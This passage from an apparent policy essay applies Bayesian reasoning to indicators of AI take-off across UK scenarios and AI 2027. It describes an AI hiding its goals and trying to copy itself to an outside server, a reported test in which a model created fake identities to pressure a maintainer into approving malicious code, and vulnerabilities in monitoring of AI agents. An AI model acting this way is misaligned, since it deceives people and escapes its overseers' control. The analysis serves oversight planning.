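Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

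The two statements may be compatible. AI could have contributed a lot while overall progress stayed on trend, for example because the remaining problems had become harder. Kavukcuoglu's statement may also have been less precise than the October report. Either way, the share of code that AI writes is a poor indicator of a take-off, since it was high at a company that measured no acceleration.

### What faster research shows about the scenarios

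The UK's five scenarios make different assumptions about AI's role in AI research:

| Scenarios | AI's role in AI research | Progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Speeds it up but doesn't fully automate it | Slows after 2028 |
| Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Automates a large part, with diminishing returns | Continues, but limits on compute and data are a strain |
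| Take-Off | Automates it and sets off rapid self-improvement | Accelerates dramatically |

A doubling at one company in 2026 is compatible with all five scenarios. Even in Slow Burn, AI speeds up research, and the slowdown begins only after 2028. The doubling is still some evidence for Take-Off. If it had a 70 per cent chance of happening on the way to Take-Off and a 35 per cent chance otherwise, a planner who initially gave Take-Off a 20 per cent probability should raise it to 33 per cent.

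If METR is right, the speed-up is real, but its cause and duration remain uncertain. Anthropic's announcement mainly shows what the company expects, and it could expect further acceleration shortly before hitting a limit. If Google DeepMind's October account is right, the acceleration may not yet have spread across the industry. None of these readings shows whether AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend, and such goals are what make Take-Off so dangerous.

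A better indicator would be whether the speed-up keeps growing when compute and data don't. Diminishing returns would point towards one of the middle scenarios, and a rise from twofold to threefold and then fourfold would point towards Take-Off. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is more relevant than the doubling, though a limit may not be obvious until a company reaches it.

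### Grading AI 2027

Detailed stories with dates provide many indicators, because readers can compare each prediction with what happened. One example is *AI 2027*, which describes a race that ends in either extinction or a narrow escape. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same team, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, events that the story places in December 2027 would happen in the spring of 2029.

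By November 2026, real events seemed to have caught up with the story. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of it. The two results are compatible because they cover different periods and measure different things.

A good grade on the 2025 predictions would still be weak evidence for either ending. Those predictions were largely about more capable AI agents and rising investment, which we would also expect if AI turns out to be safe or if progress stalls in 2028. The predictions that distinguish these futures, such as AI systems deceiving their developers, come later in the story.

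The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

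Bayes' rule can show how much evidence such a change requires. Suppose someone raised their probability for 2027 from 30 to 60 per cent, which raised their odds from 0.43 to 1.5. To justify that change, the new evidence must be 3.5 times as likely if such AI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. A true doubling of the pace might be strong enough evidence, but a speed-up of 1.1 times, at the bottom of METR's range, would not be.

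The main evidence for the revised forecasts was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecasts may therefore not be independent support for someone who has already changed their mind because of METR's assessment.

### When a scenario hides its own signs

In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its goals so well that incidents look isolated or spurious. Developers then apply fixes that appear to work.

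The same events would occur in Augmented Growth, a much safer world where dangerous incidents lead developers to make AI systems more secure and the fixes really work. If an apparently successful fix has a 90 per cent chance of following an incident in either world, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred such fixes would leave a planner's belief in Take-Off at 20 per cent. If the hidden system was especially good at making fixes look effective, each apparent success should make the planner slightly more worried.

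Real incidents can be just as hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Some incidents like this would probably occur in both safe and dangerous futures.

The UK scenario does contain one sign that would be hard to explain away, a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. If such a memo had a 30 per cent chance of appearing in Take-Off and a 2 per cent chance otherwise, seeing it would raise a planner's probability for Take-Off from 20 to 79 per cent. In the story, the race with China leads people to dismiss their concerns. A government that had agreed in advance how to respond to such a memo would find it harder to dismiss, but it can't rely on one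 being leaked.

One reply is to watch institutions and incentives instead of the AI system. In Take-Off, companies and governments neglect safety to keep up with rivals, give AI control of critical systems and approve recommendations they barely understand. An auditor could look for all of this without knowing the AI's goals. Stix and colleagues call it a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. These indicators show how much damage a misaligned system could do, but not whether any system is misaligned.

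Outside access could help with that, depending on what the outsiders can do. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested only minor changes. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find errors in its argument, but they can't discover an incident that the company has missed.

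Deeper access lets outsiders test whether a company's safeguards would detect a problem. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. When a monitoring system has such gaps, a lack of alarms is weaker evidence of safety.

Outsiders could also plant hidden goals in test models and see how many the company's auditors detect. If the auditors caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly accused 10 per cent of harmless models, a clean result for a new model would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. But this assumes that a real hidden goal is as easy to detect as a planted one. A system much better at deception than the test models might pass every time, and the likelihood ratio for a clean result would then be close to 1.

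The remaining option is to act without waiting for a signal. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies and governments use an AI system, what it can affect and what it may do without approval. For example, the AI system that schedules repairs to a power grid could be allowed to take only one backup line out of service at a time. This limit protects the grid whether the system is misaligned, faulty or controlled by a saboteur, so operators can set it without knowing which of these applies.

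The earlier rule for triggers supports this approach. If missing the dangerous scenario does ten times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution, precautions are worthwhile once the scenario's probability is above 9 per cent. A planner who starts at 20 per cent and has no indicator that could lower that figure below 9 per cent gains nothing by waiting.

The restrictions make an AI system slower and less useful, because it needs permission for every important action. In Take-Off, people refuse to accept this kind of disadvantage for fear that a rival will overtake them. A government that wanted to keep such limits in place during a race would probably have to make them binding on all its own companies and negotiate similar ones with its rivals, before any of them had evidence that the danger was real.
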